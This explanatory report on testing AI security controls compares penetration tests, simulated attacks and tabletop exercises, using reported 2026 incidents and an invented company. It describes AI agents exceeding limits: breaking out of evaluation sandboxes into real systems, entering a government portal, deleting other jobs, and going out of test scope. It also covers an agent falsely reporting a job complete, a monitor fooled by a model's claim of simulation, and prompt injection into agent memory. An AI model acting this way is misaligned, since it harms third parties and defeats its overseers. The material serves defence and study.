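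Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Guardian, adds that Services Australia notified the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, on 15 September. It first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, 12 days after OpenAI emailed to offer a briefing and supporting evidence.

The direct damage seems to have been small. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent read patients' records or personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", as Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported.

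The delay had three parts, and a tabletop exercise would have helped with only the second and third. For up to 54 days OpenAI didn't know what its agent had done. That was a failure of monitoring, and discussing whom to notify would not have shortened it. For the next 29 days or so OpenAI knew and didn't tell Australia. Then the news took nine days to get from an inbox to the centre of government. The second and third parts make up about 38 of the 92 days, or two-fifths, and both depended on people deciding what to do with information they had.

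OpenAI says its part of the delay came from wanting to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete. It now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. An early warning may be wrong and can cause alarm, while a complete one may arrive too late to be useful, but a company can decide in advance how to handle this dilemma. In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator at OpenAI could have announced that one of its agents had entered a foreign government's server, that nobody yet knew what it had read, and that the full analysis would take a month. The players would then have had to say whom they would tell that day.

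The form of the message also mattered. OpenAI's email described a "security vulnerability" and went to the address where any member of the public can report one. Services Australia treated it as such a report and spent its first working days establishing whether the flaw was real. That is a sensible response to a stranger's tip, but it was less suitable for a message in which one of the world's largest AI companies admitted that its own model had already used the flaw.

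The incident also didn't fit the usual categories of attack and malfunction, because the agent acted like an intruder although nobody had told it to break in. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), found that the government's incident processes were well designed and tested for malicious activity but "not designed to identify and respond to novel incidents of this kind". Officials weren't sure how novel the incident was, so they were slow to consider its wider implications. PM&C also judged the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate.

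Australia has since moved away from relying on goodwill. Information Age reports that the government plans an AI safety regulator able to penalise companies that don't "rapidly" notify it of cybersecurity incidents. A legal deadline would address the 29 days, but it wouldn't ensure that anyone checks an inbox more often.

### Do exercises improve the response?

Government agencies routinely recommend exercises. NCSC New Zealand's *How to Act Now to Prepare for Frontier AI*, for example, advises organisations to exercise their incident response, continuity and recovery plans regularly. The advice is reasonable, but it includes no estimate of how much better an organisation that follows it will do in a real incident.

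Much of the argument for exercises consists of participants' opinions. CISA's announcement of the Reston exercise quotes representatives of ten companies, all of them positive. None mentions a plan that failed or a response that became faster. One chief executive praised "the insights we will gain", though the exercise had ended the day before. Several of the companies sell AI security products, and all had an interest in good relations with the agency.

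Participants' confidence has some value, since people who have met are more likely to call each other. But it's a poor measure of readiness, because an easy scenario leaves everyone pleased. A well-run exercise ought to leave some players less confident than before, because they have found out what they don't know.

After-action reports are better evidence if they record what went wrong. Organisations usually keep them private, though some are public, such as CISA's *Cyber Storm IX* (2024), the report on a large American exercise. Even a frank report only describes how people behaved in the exercise, so readers still have to guess how they would behave in an emergency.

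Romans had named knowing whom to contact as a main result of the Reston exercise, and the Medicare case accidentally tested that claim. OpenAI took part in the exercise in 2024, and the Australian Signals Directorate's cybersecurity centre observed it. Two years later, when OpenAI had something urgent to tell Australia, it wrote to a public inbox at a different agency, which took five days to bring in the Directorate.

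The case suggests that contacts made at a one-off event don't last unless somebody writes them into a plan and keeps them current. But it would be unfair to call the exercise a failure. CISA had designed it around American contacts and an incident involving an AI system, while in 2026 the AI system was the intruder. The people who wrote the email may also never have heard of the meeting in Reston.

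PM&C's finding suggests something similar. Australian agencies had tested their processes for malicious attacks, and the technical work on the Medicare flaw went fairly quickly once somebody had read the email. The team confirmed the flaw within four days, including a weekend. Recognising an unfamiliar kind of incident and telling the rest of government was slower. One case can't show whether this happened because exercises mainly improve the response to situations people have rehearsed, or because exercises made no difference and the technical problems were simply easier.

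Insurers have data linking exercises to losses, but companies that hold exercises are probably more careful in other ways too. A company can collect better evidence on itself. Suppose Fernhill has two teams that take turns on duty. It could hold the tabletop exercise with one team in March and the other in May, and in April send each team the same unannounced alert and time the response. If the team that had practised suspended the payment account in 15 minutes and the other took two hours, the exercise probably helped. With only two teams, the difference could be luck, or one team could be better, so Fernhill would want to repeat the comparison with a new scenario and the order reversed.

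### Backups, alerts and off-switches

The main limit of a tabletop exercise is that the players' answers depend on equipment nobody has checked. If a player says "we'd get an alert", the discussion continues as if the alert had arrived. Even when an alert does arrive, someone may close it, as an analyst did in Fernhill's simulated attack.

The more of these assumptions a plan depends on, the less likely it is to work. Suppose Fernhill's plan for the Saturday night needs four things to go right: the alert reaches somebody, the engineer answers the phone, the off-switch works, and the backup of the customer records is intact. People in the meeting room assume all four will happen, but if each has an independent 90% chance, all four go right only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

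For example, if someone in an exercise had asked a Services Australia official how quickly the agency would see a warning sent to the Medicare inbox, the official could truthfully have said that the team checked it every day. The players would have written down a delay of at most 24 hours, but the actual delay was 35 and a half hours. A sweep at the same time each day can't leave an email waiting that long, so either the timing varied or the sweep on 10 September missed the message. Anyone could have discovered this beforehand by sending a test email in the middle of the night and waiting for a reply.

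Services Australia had also been warned about recovery two years earlier, when the Australian National Audit Office's *Management of cyber security incidents* found that it was not well placed to ensure business continuity or disaster recovery after a significant incident. GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024) notes that the auditors rated the agency's arrangements for managing incidents "partly effective". The Medicare breach didn't test recovery because, as far as OpenAI could tell, the agent deleted nothing. Staff at an agency in that position could still talk fluently about restoring a service from backups.

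Official advice has begun to stress this difference between having a control and knowing that it works. In June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that leaders should not assume their existing controls are sufficient, and need to be confident that those controls will work in a real incident, according to a summary by RIMPA (2026), a professional body for records managers. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026) tells organisations to exercise their response plans, including restoring from backups that are recent, tested and protected from tampering.

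The observers' notes are the best starting point for choosing what to test after the exercise. Whenever a player relies on something that nobody in the room has seen work, an observer can write it down, and the after-action report can name the person who will test it.

| What a player says | What Fernhill should try |
|---|---|
| "The engineer on duty would pick up" | Ring the number on several nights without warning |
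| "We'd go back to last month's model" | Load it on a spare server, time it, and check that it works with the current instructions and tools |
| "We'd restore the records from backup" | Restore a copy and compare it with the original |
| "We'd suspend the payment account" | Suspend a test account while the agent is issuing refunds with it |

Even if the engineer on duty answers all ten test calls, the true rate of missed calls could still be as high as 26%, by the same 95% bound as for ten failed attacks on a model. The last check is more likely to produce a surprise. A payment system may queue refunds and send them to the bank in batches, so suspending the account might stop new requests while several hundred refunds already in the queue still go out at midnight.

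## Which method would catch which failure?

A company that can afford only one exercise this year has to decide which question about its controls most needs an answer.

| | External penetration test | Simulated attack | Tabletop exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answered | Can a skilled outsider break this part of the system? | Would this attacker reach the goal before the staff stopped the attack? | Do the people in charge know what to decide, and who decides it? |
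| Layers reached | Infrastructure, application and model behaviour, within the scope | Any of the five, but only along the attacker's route | People and procedures |
| Who knows in advance | Usually the security team and the developers | A few senior people | Everyone taking part, though not what will happen in the scenario |
| What is measured | Weaknesses found, and success rates of repeated attacks | Techniques blocked and detected, time to detect, time to contain | Estimated time to a decision, and gaps in the plan |
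| Cost | Weeks of specialists' time | Months of work, sometimes most of a year | An afternoon, plus the planning |
| Typical false comfort | "They found nothing", when the weak part was out of scope | "We caught them", when the red team made a mistake | "We'd get an alert", when nobody has checked the alert |

Even a company that pays for all three can miss a failure, if nobody puts the results together.

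### Two terabytes in 44 hours

Suppose Fernhill trains a much larger model, with weights that fill 2 terabytes, and limits all traffic leaving the weight servers to 100 megabits per second. Two terabytes is 16 trillion bits, so a thief would need 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, to copy the weights out. That gives Fernhill almost two days to notice and cut the link, although the limit alone doesn't prevent theft. Real developers do this too. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of a document Anthropic had just published, lists outbound bandwidth limits among ten controls that protect the company's weights.

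Fernhill tests the control three times, with these invented results:

| Exercise | Result | What a manager might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | Consultants reach the weight servers from an engineer's laptop, and confirm that a transfer can't go faster than 100 megabits per second | There is a route to close, but the limit works |
| Simulated theft | A red team starts copying out 2 terabytes of dummy data, and the security team recognises the theft after 30 hours | We caught it with 14 hours to spare |
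| Tabletop exercise | The players would need 20 hours from the alarm to cut the link | We can decide in less than half the time available |

The thief keeps copying while the managers deliberate. Detecting the theft takes 30 hours and cutting the link takes another 20, so the link is cut after 50 hours, more than five hours after the thief has finished copying. The control fails, and no single exercise could have shown this.

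If Fernhill could cut the link within 4 hours of the alarm, the total would be 34 hours and the control would work, though the thief would still get about three-quarters of the file. A model missing a quarter of its weights won't run properly, but a skilled thief might be able to rebuild some of it.

The 20 hours are easier to reduce than they look. The exercise itself doesn't last that long, so the figure is a sum of the players' estimates: perhaps 6 hours to rule out a legitimate backup, 5 to reach the chief executive, 3 for the lawyers and 6 for the data-centre company to act. Fernhill could let the analyst on duty disconnect the weight servers first and explain later. It could also keep the decision process as it is and lower the limit to 80 megabits per second. Copying would then take nearly 56 hours, so the control would work even with the slow decision, but every legitimate transfer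 would be slower too.

All three numbers are less certain than the arithmetic suggests. The figure of 44 hours holds only if there is one way out. If a second link has its own limit of 100 megabits, a thief who uses both needs only 22 hours and would finish before the security team notices anything. The consultants could find the second link only if the scope includes it. The size of the model matters just as much. If Fernhill's current model takes up 200 gigabytes, a thief could copy it in under four and a half hours, and the limit would barely help a team that takes 30 hours to react.

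The 30-hour figure comes from one attempt and depends on the size of the dummy file. A red team might prefer a 10-gigabyte file because it is easier to handle. But that file would leave the network in 13 minutes, so the exercise would show very little about how the defenders react to a transfer that lasts two days.

Suppose the real time to detect were equally likely to be anything from 20 to 40 hours. If the decision took 20 hours, the control would hold only when detection took less than about 24 hours, which would happen 22% of the time. If the decision took 4 hours, the control would always hold, though with less than half an hour to spare in the worst case.

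At many companies the three reports would go to different people. Engineers would get the consultants' findings, the head of security would get the red team's, and the chief executive would get those from the tabletop exercise. Fernhill can avoid this if, before hiring anyone, it writes down the inequality (time to detect plus time to cut the link must be less than the time to copy) and decides which exercise will supply each number.

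### Eleven months without a filter

Fernhill's numbers are invented, but Anthropic disclosed several real control failures in 2026 in enough detail to ask which method could have found them. The answers below are inferences made in hindsight from published accounts, except where Anthropic gave its own view.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, describes two of the failures. The larger one concerns classifiers, programs that read a model's conversations and block those that could help somebody make a biological weapon. Anthropic first released models with this protection in May 2025, but according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the classifiers did not run on any traffic from the company's human-feedback platforms until April 2026. Contractors use these platforms to talk to models and rate their answers,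 and Anthropic uses the results in training. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted these people.

The cause was a setting intended for internal use, which switched off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged. Nobody could find the gap by looking through the alerts, because this traffic produced none.

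A penetration tester with an ordinary contractor's account could probably have found the problem on the first day by sending a request that the classifiers were supposed to block and getting an answer. But the test's scope would have had to include the feedback platforms. Anthropic's previous risk report, from February 2026, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", so a threat model from that period would probably have left them out too. Consultants who tested only the public product would have seen the classifiers block their requests and reported no problem.

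A red team might have found the gap by posing as a contractor who wants help with a weapon. That would be a plausible scenario for a threat-led test, but an expensive way to find a wrong setting. The test would also have been useful for showing that the defenders had no record of the red team's requests, which would have emerged when the two sides compared their records afterwards, as they do in the European tests.

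In a tabletop exercise, a participant would probably have said that the classifiers would flag a contractor who asked about pathogens. The exercise would have helped only if somebody had tested that claim the next day.

If a platform where people are paid to write dangerous requests never raises an alarm, somebody should suspect that its classifier isn't working. Anthropic later had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search the old transcripts, and the model marked 1,197 as high risk, or more than three a day. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from people whose job was adversarial prompting. A working classifier would presumably have flagged many of the same conversations.

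The Next Web reports that staff read the 62 flagged transcripts that came from neither Anthropic's teams nor adversarial-prompting exercises, plus 30 randomly chosen transcripts from those exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

That is probably right, but 30 transcripts is a small sample of the roughly 378 that the figures imply came from the exercises. Even if the 30 were chosen at random and contained no misuse, the 95% upper bound on the misuse rate would be around 9%, or 34 transcripts. This group also matters more than its label suggests. Anthropic concedes that someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, for example in adversarial prompting. That person's requests would have looked like everyone else's work.

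### The contractors' key

The second failure happened on the same platforms. In April 2026, an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors at its data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a secret code that lets software send requests to a model. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, among the company's most capable models at the time, which was exposed without the biological classifiers for roughly two weeks. Anthropic stopped the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors did not get model weights or customer data.

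Penetration testers routinely look for this sort of weakness by logging in as an ordinary user and trying to get something that the user shouldn't have. Of the failures discussed here, a conventional test would have been most likely to catch this one, again provided that the vendors' platform was in scope.

The route was open for several weeks before the tip arrived, and Anthropic then closed it in 90 minutes. A tabletop exercise in March would probably have gone well, because the staff evidently knew whom to call and what to switch off. But it might have made Anthropic more confident without revealing that it could miss such an intrusion altogether. A simulated attack would have been more useful, because a red team with a stolen key could have sent requests from the wrong place until somebody noticed. Anthropic would then have had a detection time to compare with the 90 minutes it took to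 close the route.

The two failures also made each other worse. The key mattered more because no classifiers were limiting what its holder could ask. A security team can't rely on a second layer of defence unless someone has checked that it is on.

### Evaluations that could reach the internet

To measure how well their models can attack computers, AI developers give them practice targets in an environment that is supposed to be sealed off from the internet. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of such an environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic began reviewing its own records two days later.

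Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that some test environments run with Irregular, an outside company that builds such tests, had an open internet connection because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The models had been told that they had no internet access. In six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, a model gained unauthorised access to real systems, which belonged to three organisations in all. Anthropic reached two of the organisations before it published the report, and neither had noticed.

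*OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that incidents at all three developers involved one vendor. If so, one supplier's settings affected several companies, and a test of any one company's own network would have missed those settings.

The simplest test would have been to try opening an outside web page from inside the environment before an evaluation. If the page loads, the environment isn't sealed. The result doesn't depend on the model, and the test doesn't need repeating. The models' behaviour was a very poor guide to whether the environment was sealed, because a model broke into a real system in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. If all runs were alike, someone who watched a thousand of them would have had only a 4% chance of seeing a break-in, even with the connection open the whole time.

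Anthropic similarly wrote that checking every path to the internet beforehand and watching the logs live would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. A company-wide security effort that began in April had missed evaluations, and "third-party evaluations above all". Anthropic had watched some high-risk evaluations live, but it had generally only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

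The sample may have been tiny, since *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* places the incidents in a category of traffic of which Anthropic's monitor read 0.2%. If the monitor had picked whole runs at random, it would have had about a 1.2% chance of including at least one of the six. Picking single exchanges would have improved the odds, because the runs were long, but the monitor would then have had to detect the danger from a fragment.

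An external penetration test could have found the open connection if Irregular had agreed to let testers inside. But the test would probably have covered only Anthropic's own network, for the same reason that Meta's testers left Fastly's software alone. A conventional red team would have been trying to break in, so it would have had little reason to check whether anything could get out of a practice range.

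A tabletop exercise would have caught the problem only if somebody had asked "How do we know that it's sealed?" and refused to accept the contract or the model's instructions as an answer. It might have helped more with the aftermath, but Anthropic managed that fairly well. Anthropic identified the three incidents on a Friday and notified Irregular and the affected organisations the following Monday, whereas OpenAI took about 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare portal.

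### The case that the first review missed

Anthropic's first review also had a gap. In a letter, the office of US Rep. Casar asked what period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, and whether Anthropic could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones.

In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Because there were so many transcripts and the company wanted to publish quickly, it had used an AI agent to search for the relevant ones. The search missed a set of evaluations that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while collecting files for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems and had agreed to investigate.

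A review, like a penetration test, can't find anything outside its scope. A better reader wouldn't have found the missing transcripts, because they weren't in the set being reviewed. The figure of 141,006 covers only what the search returned.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. A first scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The result is much stronger evidence than the first review, partly because finding the four known cases again tested the search's ability to detect such incidents, as planted flaws would. That test was limited, though, because there were only four cases and all came from one vendor's environments. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions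 in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases, including some on government websites, which the company considered significantly less severe.

Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the original incidents, which is close to what breach and attack simulation does. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, caught them reliably. A set of monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards missed one of the three main incidents, because the model had written that its surroundings were simulated and the monitors treated that claim as true. Confirming that the monitors were running would not have revealed this failure, since they had read the right transcript but reached the wrong conclusion.

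### What each method could have found

| Failure | Penetration test | Simulated attack | Tabletop exercise | Routine check that the control is on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers off for feedback vendors | Very likely, from a contractor's account | Possible, if the red team played a contractor | Only if somebody tested an assumption afterwards | Very likely, if the list included the vendors |
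| Contractors obtained an API key | Likely, if the vendors' platform was in scope | Likely, and it would have timed the detection | Unlikely | Unlikely, because the cause was a flaw and no control was off |
| Evaluations had internet access | Likely, from inside the environment | Unlikely in the usual form | Only if somebody tested an assumption afterwards | Very likely, within minutes |

These verdicts are inferences. They lean towards the last column, whatever its merits, because publicly reported failures are mostly ones that the company's tests missed. Companies quietly fix the failures that a penetration test finds in time and seldom report them. All three failures also come from Anthropic, which discloses more than most developers, so they can't show how common each kind is.

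Still, two of the three had little to do with a clever attacker. A control that worked in one place was absent in another, and nobody knew. The *Risk Report* includes more examples. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes a passage about filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of the training data. They were misconfigured and filtered nothing for several generations of models "without anyone noticing". In another example, an employee whose AI use Anthropic didn't monitor gave an agent a broad task on a cluster of sensitive machines, and one of its sub-agents deleted a large number of other jobs. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that people found out only because of the deletion.

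None of the three methods is guaranteed to find such a gap, because each covers only part of the system. A penetration tester works within a scope, a red team follows a route, and the players in a tabletop exercise discuss the system as they imagine it. For example, a METR staff member spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking the monitoring of Anthropic's internal AI use and found several new weaknesses. But this tested only one control, and another was off for 50,000 people during the same months.

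The more systems a company has, the more likely it is that a control is off somewhere, and a tester with limited time may miss it. Suppose a control has to be on in 40 places, with an independent 98% chance of being on in each. The chance that it's on in all 40 is only about 45%. If it's off in exactly one, a tester who has time to check five places chosen at random has a one in eight chance of finding the gap.

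### Checking that a control is on everywhere

A routine check tests something much simpler than a penetration test does, so a company can run it everywhere, every day. Each night, a script at Fernhill could use every account that can issue refunds to request $201 for an invented customer. The payment system should refuse each time. The request from the old chat tool's account would go through on the first night, and Fernhill would know about the gap by morning.

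The same idea would have suited Anthropic's failures. The classifiers could be set to always block a harmless test phrase. Sending that phrase through every route to a model would show where they weren't running. A machine inside each evaluation environment could try to reach an outside address to check the environment's isolation. Anthropic now asks for something similar from partners that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards. They have to verify the isolation before every evaluation. They should also have the model itself try to escape, under close supervision, which is closer to a small penetration test.

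The script has to check that the payment system refuses the $201 payment and that the refusal is logged. If no entry reaches the log, only half of the control is working. Anthropic's classifier setting switched off both halves, but a company could lose only the logging and not notice for months.

Frequent tests shorten the time a fault goes undetected. If a fault can start on any day and the company tests once a year, it will last six months on average before the next test, even if that test is certain to find it. With a test every three years, the usual interval for European banks, it will last 18 months on average. A nightly check finds it within a day. At the average rate on Anthropic's feedback platforms, a day's delay would have exposed about 400,000 exchanges instead of 133 million.

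The hard part is listing every place to check. Anthropic's setting was on platforms that its February risk assessment had left out, and a script written from that assessment would have missed them too. The list therefore needs a source that doesn't depend on anyone's memory. Fernhill's bank statements show every account that has ever issued a refund. An AI developer presumably knows from its computing records how many exchanges its models handled in a month, and can compare that with the number the classifiers scanned. In Anthropic's case, the totals would have differed by roughly 12 million a month.

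Exceptions need the same attention, because people usually create them for a good reason. For example, engineers have to be able to run a model without its classifiers to test it. If every exception has an owner and expires after 30 days, the owner has to ask for it again to keep it, and may notice that it now covers 50,000 outside users.

Passing a check shows very little about how hard an environment is to escape. In the OpenAI case, the environment was sealed, but the models got out through a previously unknown vulnerability. A nightly attempt to open a web page would have failed every time, so the check would have passed. Finding that kind of weakness takes a skilled attacker with time to think.

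People can also learn to ignore a check. Anthropic reports that when automated monitors looked for training environments with tasks a model could cheat on, human reviewers dismissed some of the warnings as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. People might also miss a check that has stopped working. If a script that reports 40 passes every morning crashes one night and sends nothing, they might assume that all is well. Fernhill can guard against that by switching off the refund limit on a test account once a month, without telling the person who reads the results, and seeing whether anyone calls.

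## What changes when AI agents do the testing?

AI agents can now sometimes find an unplanned way into a well-defended network without help, a task that used to take a skilled person with time to think. The clearest evidence comes from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the UK's AI Security Institute uses to test models.

### Zero Energy

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy as the institute's hardest network to date, with stronger security controls than earlier ones and no deliberately planted route in. Constantin (2026) reported on 2 December, in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, that the institute spent five months on the network with the security firm SpecterOps.

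OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all 12 of its runs, and the older GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Based on the 12 successes, the 95% lower bound on GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on this network is about 78%.

The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company might have noticed the intrusion. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the older Astra consistently found and exploited serious flaws, but it failed against fully hardened targets and scored 52% for evasion, hardly better than Sol's 51%.

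Even so, these results make most of the research on AI testers out of date. *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) describes a review of 111 studies from 2025 and 2026. The agents in those studies could handle single stages of an attack but lost track of passwords, sessions and routes between stages. On one benchmark, the success rate over a whole attack was 31%, a figure that is now mainly of historical interest.

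Fernhill's staff took 78 hours to recognise the simulated attack on the refund agent. GPT-6.2 Astra could do five runs of median length, one after another, in that time.

### The same attack 400 times

A client who pays for one run of an AI tester needs to know whether a second run would find the same flaws. Erdem (2026) measured this in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* by having four models attack the same target 100 times each. The target had a web shop open to SQL injection, a remote login with a weak password, and a file server that let anyone in and held a file of passwords. Each model got the same instructions and up to 25 steps.

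| Model | Runs that exploited all three services | Runs that exploited none | Runs that found the SQL injection | Runs that tried the file server's passwords on the remote login |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 8 | 92 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 31 | 69 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 0 | 69 | 49 |
| Qwen2.5-coder 14B | 25 | 21 | 44 | 57 |

These are old models and the weaknesses were easy, so the success rates are a poor guide to current testers. How the runs failed is more useful. In 52 runs, Qwen declared the job complete before it had exploited all three services. A client who read only the last message would have thought the test was finished.

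Claude failed only in runs cut short by overloaded Anthropic servers, which happened 39 times. Every uninterrupted run exploited all three services. Erdem's first draft counted the interruptions as refusals, a mistake found only by checking the full logs. An interrupted test can look like a clean one, so a test report has to show that the test ran to the end.

Repeating a test helps if the first run was unlucky. Qwen found the SQL injection in 44% of runs, so five runs would find it at least once about 94% of the time. But Claude and Gemini never tried the file server's passwords on the remote login in 200 runs, although a human tester would probably try that early. The cause may be Erdem's software rather than the models. It kept only about the last five exchanges of each conversation, so the models may have lost the passwords before they could use them. Either way, more runs with the same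 set-up would probably miss the same route.

Blind spots like this limit how much repeated clean runs can prove. Suppose Fernhill replaces its consultants with an agent that finds 60% of serious flaws, the same share the consultants found. If the runs were independent, five clean ones would lower the chance of a serious flaw from 30% to about 0.4%. But suppose the agent misses the same 30% of serious flaws on every run and finds the rest about 86% of the time, which still makes 60% overall. One clean run then lowers the chance to 14.6%, as before, but further clean runs can never lower it below about 11.4%.

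### Forty testers, half of them with a model

In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people and matched them in 20 pairs, mainly by testing experience. One person in each pair could use Claude Code, a coding agent, running on the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, while the other could not use any language model. Everybody had eight hours to attack an identical network, parts of which were out of scope. The researchers also ran the same agent once without human guidance.

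| | People without a model | People with a model | Agent alone, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid findings, average | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Score weighted by severity, average | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Got findings on the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Tested something out of scope | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 | Yes |
| Out-of-scope actions, total | 8 | 505 | 73 |

The person with the model scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, although the highest score, 158, went to someone without one. The agent working alone had many findings but never got past the outer machines, because it kept working on one web application. The Zero Energy runs suggest that a stronger model might well have got further.

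People were most useful when the model was about to stop. One participant's model concluded that it had tried every way in, but it later reached the internal network after the participant told it to keep looking. Another participant accepted a similar conclusion and stopped. An agent's report that nothing is left to try is therefore weak evidence that the network is secure.

The models also led most of their users to the same entry point. Of the 13 model users who reached the internal network, 12 got in through the same web application. Two of the three people who got in without a model went through the network's gateway instead. No model user got in that way, and only one model tried, after its user suggested it. A client who had hired only the model users could have fixed the web application and left the gateway open.

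People without a model made 16 valid findings that people with one missed, including ten rated high and one critical. People with a model made 58 that people without one missed. The full list has 128 findings, so eight must have come only from the agent working alone. A client would learn more from two testers with different methods than from two runs of the same agent.

More findings also require more checking. The experts who judged the reports had to examine 411 claims from the model users, of which they rejected about 105, and 139 from the others, of which they rejected about 27. One report called a suspected flaw an account takeover although nobody had taken over an account, and another attributed stolen passwords to the wrong machine.

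### Scope and client data

An agent can go beyond the agreed scope even when its instructions are clear. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, one model suggested next steps to its user, including one that involved a network outside the scope. The user picked that step, and the model treated the choice as permission. It continued even after noticing that the network wasn't on the original list of authorised networks. Another model at first refused to test unauthorised networks, but out-of-scope actions occurred later in the same run.

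The typical tester behaved better than the total of 505 suggests, because four people accounted for 87% of it and the median was 5.5. Still, hardly anyone without a model went out of scope. The researchers recommend enforcing the scope technically, for instance by restricting which addresses the agent can reach.

This matters at Fernhill because its refund system connects to a bank. If a testing agent found a password for the bank's payment service, it might try to log in, and Fernhill can't authorise an attack on a bank. A firewall that lets the agent connect only to listed addresses would prevent this, provided somebody checks the firewall before the test. Nobody had done that check properly in Anthropic's evaluation environments. The firewall wouldn't stop the agent from doing damage within the scope of the test, such as locking real customers out of their accounts.

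The review Markovic describes recommends several further safeguards. Before an agent tries a password it has found, there should be a record of where the password came from, who owns it and where the agent may use it. The testing system should restore every file and permission the agent changed. The model that carries out an action shouldn't also decide whether the action succeeded.

A testing agent is also exposed to prompt injection, because it reads text written by strangers. Fernhill's support inbox probably contains hostile emails from real thieves, and a testing agent that searches the inbox might follow instructions in one. In one of the reviewed studies, a web page planted instructions in an agent's long-term memory, and they were still there in later sessions on other sites. If a testing company lets an agent keep its memory between clients, the agent could carry an attack from one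 client to another.

Even an agent that stays within scope may send confidential data outside Fernhill. If its model runs on a developer's servers, everything the agent reads goes there, including customers' emails, passwords and details of weaknesses that Fernhill hasn't repaired. Fernhill would want to know how long the developer keeps this data and whether it trains models on it. Running a model on Fernhill's own servers avoids the problem, but that model may be a weaker tester. In Erdem's experiment, the one model that ran locally exploited all three services least often, though it was also small.

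### What testing companies allow

CREST, an industry body that accredits security-testing companies, asked 26 providers of threat-led penetration tests how they use AI (Pogorelec, *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves*, 27 November 2026). Of these providers, 81% use AI beyond experiments, most often for writing reports and assessments, then for reconnaissance and preparation. Among those that use it to imitate particular attackers, 86% think it has made the imitation more accurate and realistic.

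Testing providers give AI limited freedom to act. None of the 11 regulated providers that answered questions about who may carry out a test lets AI do so autonomously, though one commercial provider does. Among respondents, 68% put scope and operational control in their top three risks, and the same share named client data and confidentiality. Most respondents (92%) think a tester needs the client's explicit approval before sending the client's information to an outside AI service.

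Eleven companies are a small sample. Even if they had been chosen at random, up to about 24% of regulated providers could allow autonomous testing. The 86% is also the providers' opinion of their own work. CREST warns in its report that a model's biases could make different attackers look alike, which would defeat the purpose of a test based on intelligence about a particular attacker.

In the survey, 85% of the providers said they expect future contracts to include requirements on AI, according to 商傳媒's *資安滲透測試大舉導入AI 最新調查* (2026), a Taiwanese news report.

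CREST has begun to accredit companies that use AI in ordinary penetration tests. Poireault (2026), in *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*, reported that the optional scheme began in July and that the first ten companies had qualified by September. CREST describes the accreditation as assurance that companies use AI in a "controlled, authorised and professionally supervised way". It checks how a company manages its agents, so a client still needs other evidence of how many flaws the agents find. CREST lists requirements for AI in threat-led tests as still to come.

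### Approval steps and response times

Human approval keeps an agent under control but slows it down. The delay matters little in a penetration test, but it can ruin a simulated attack meant to measure how fast the defenders respond.

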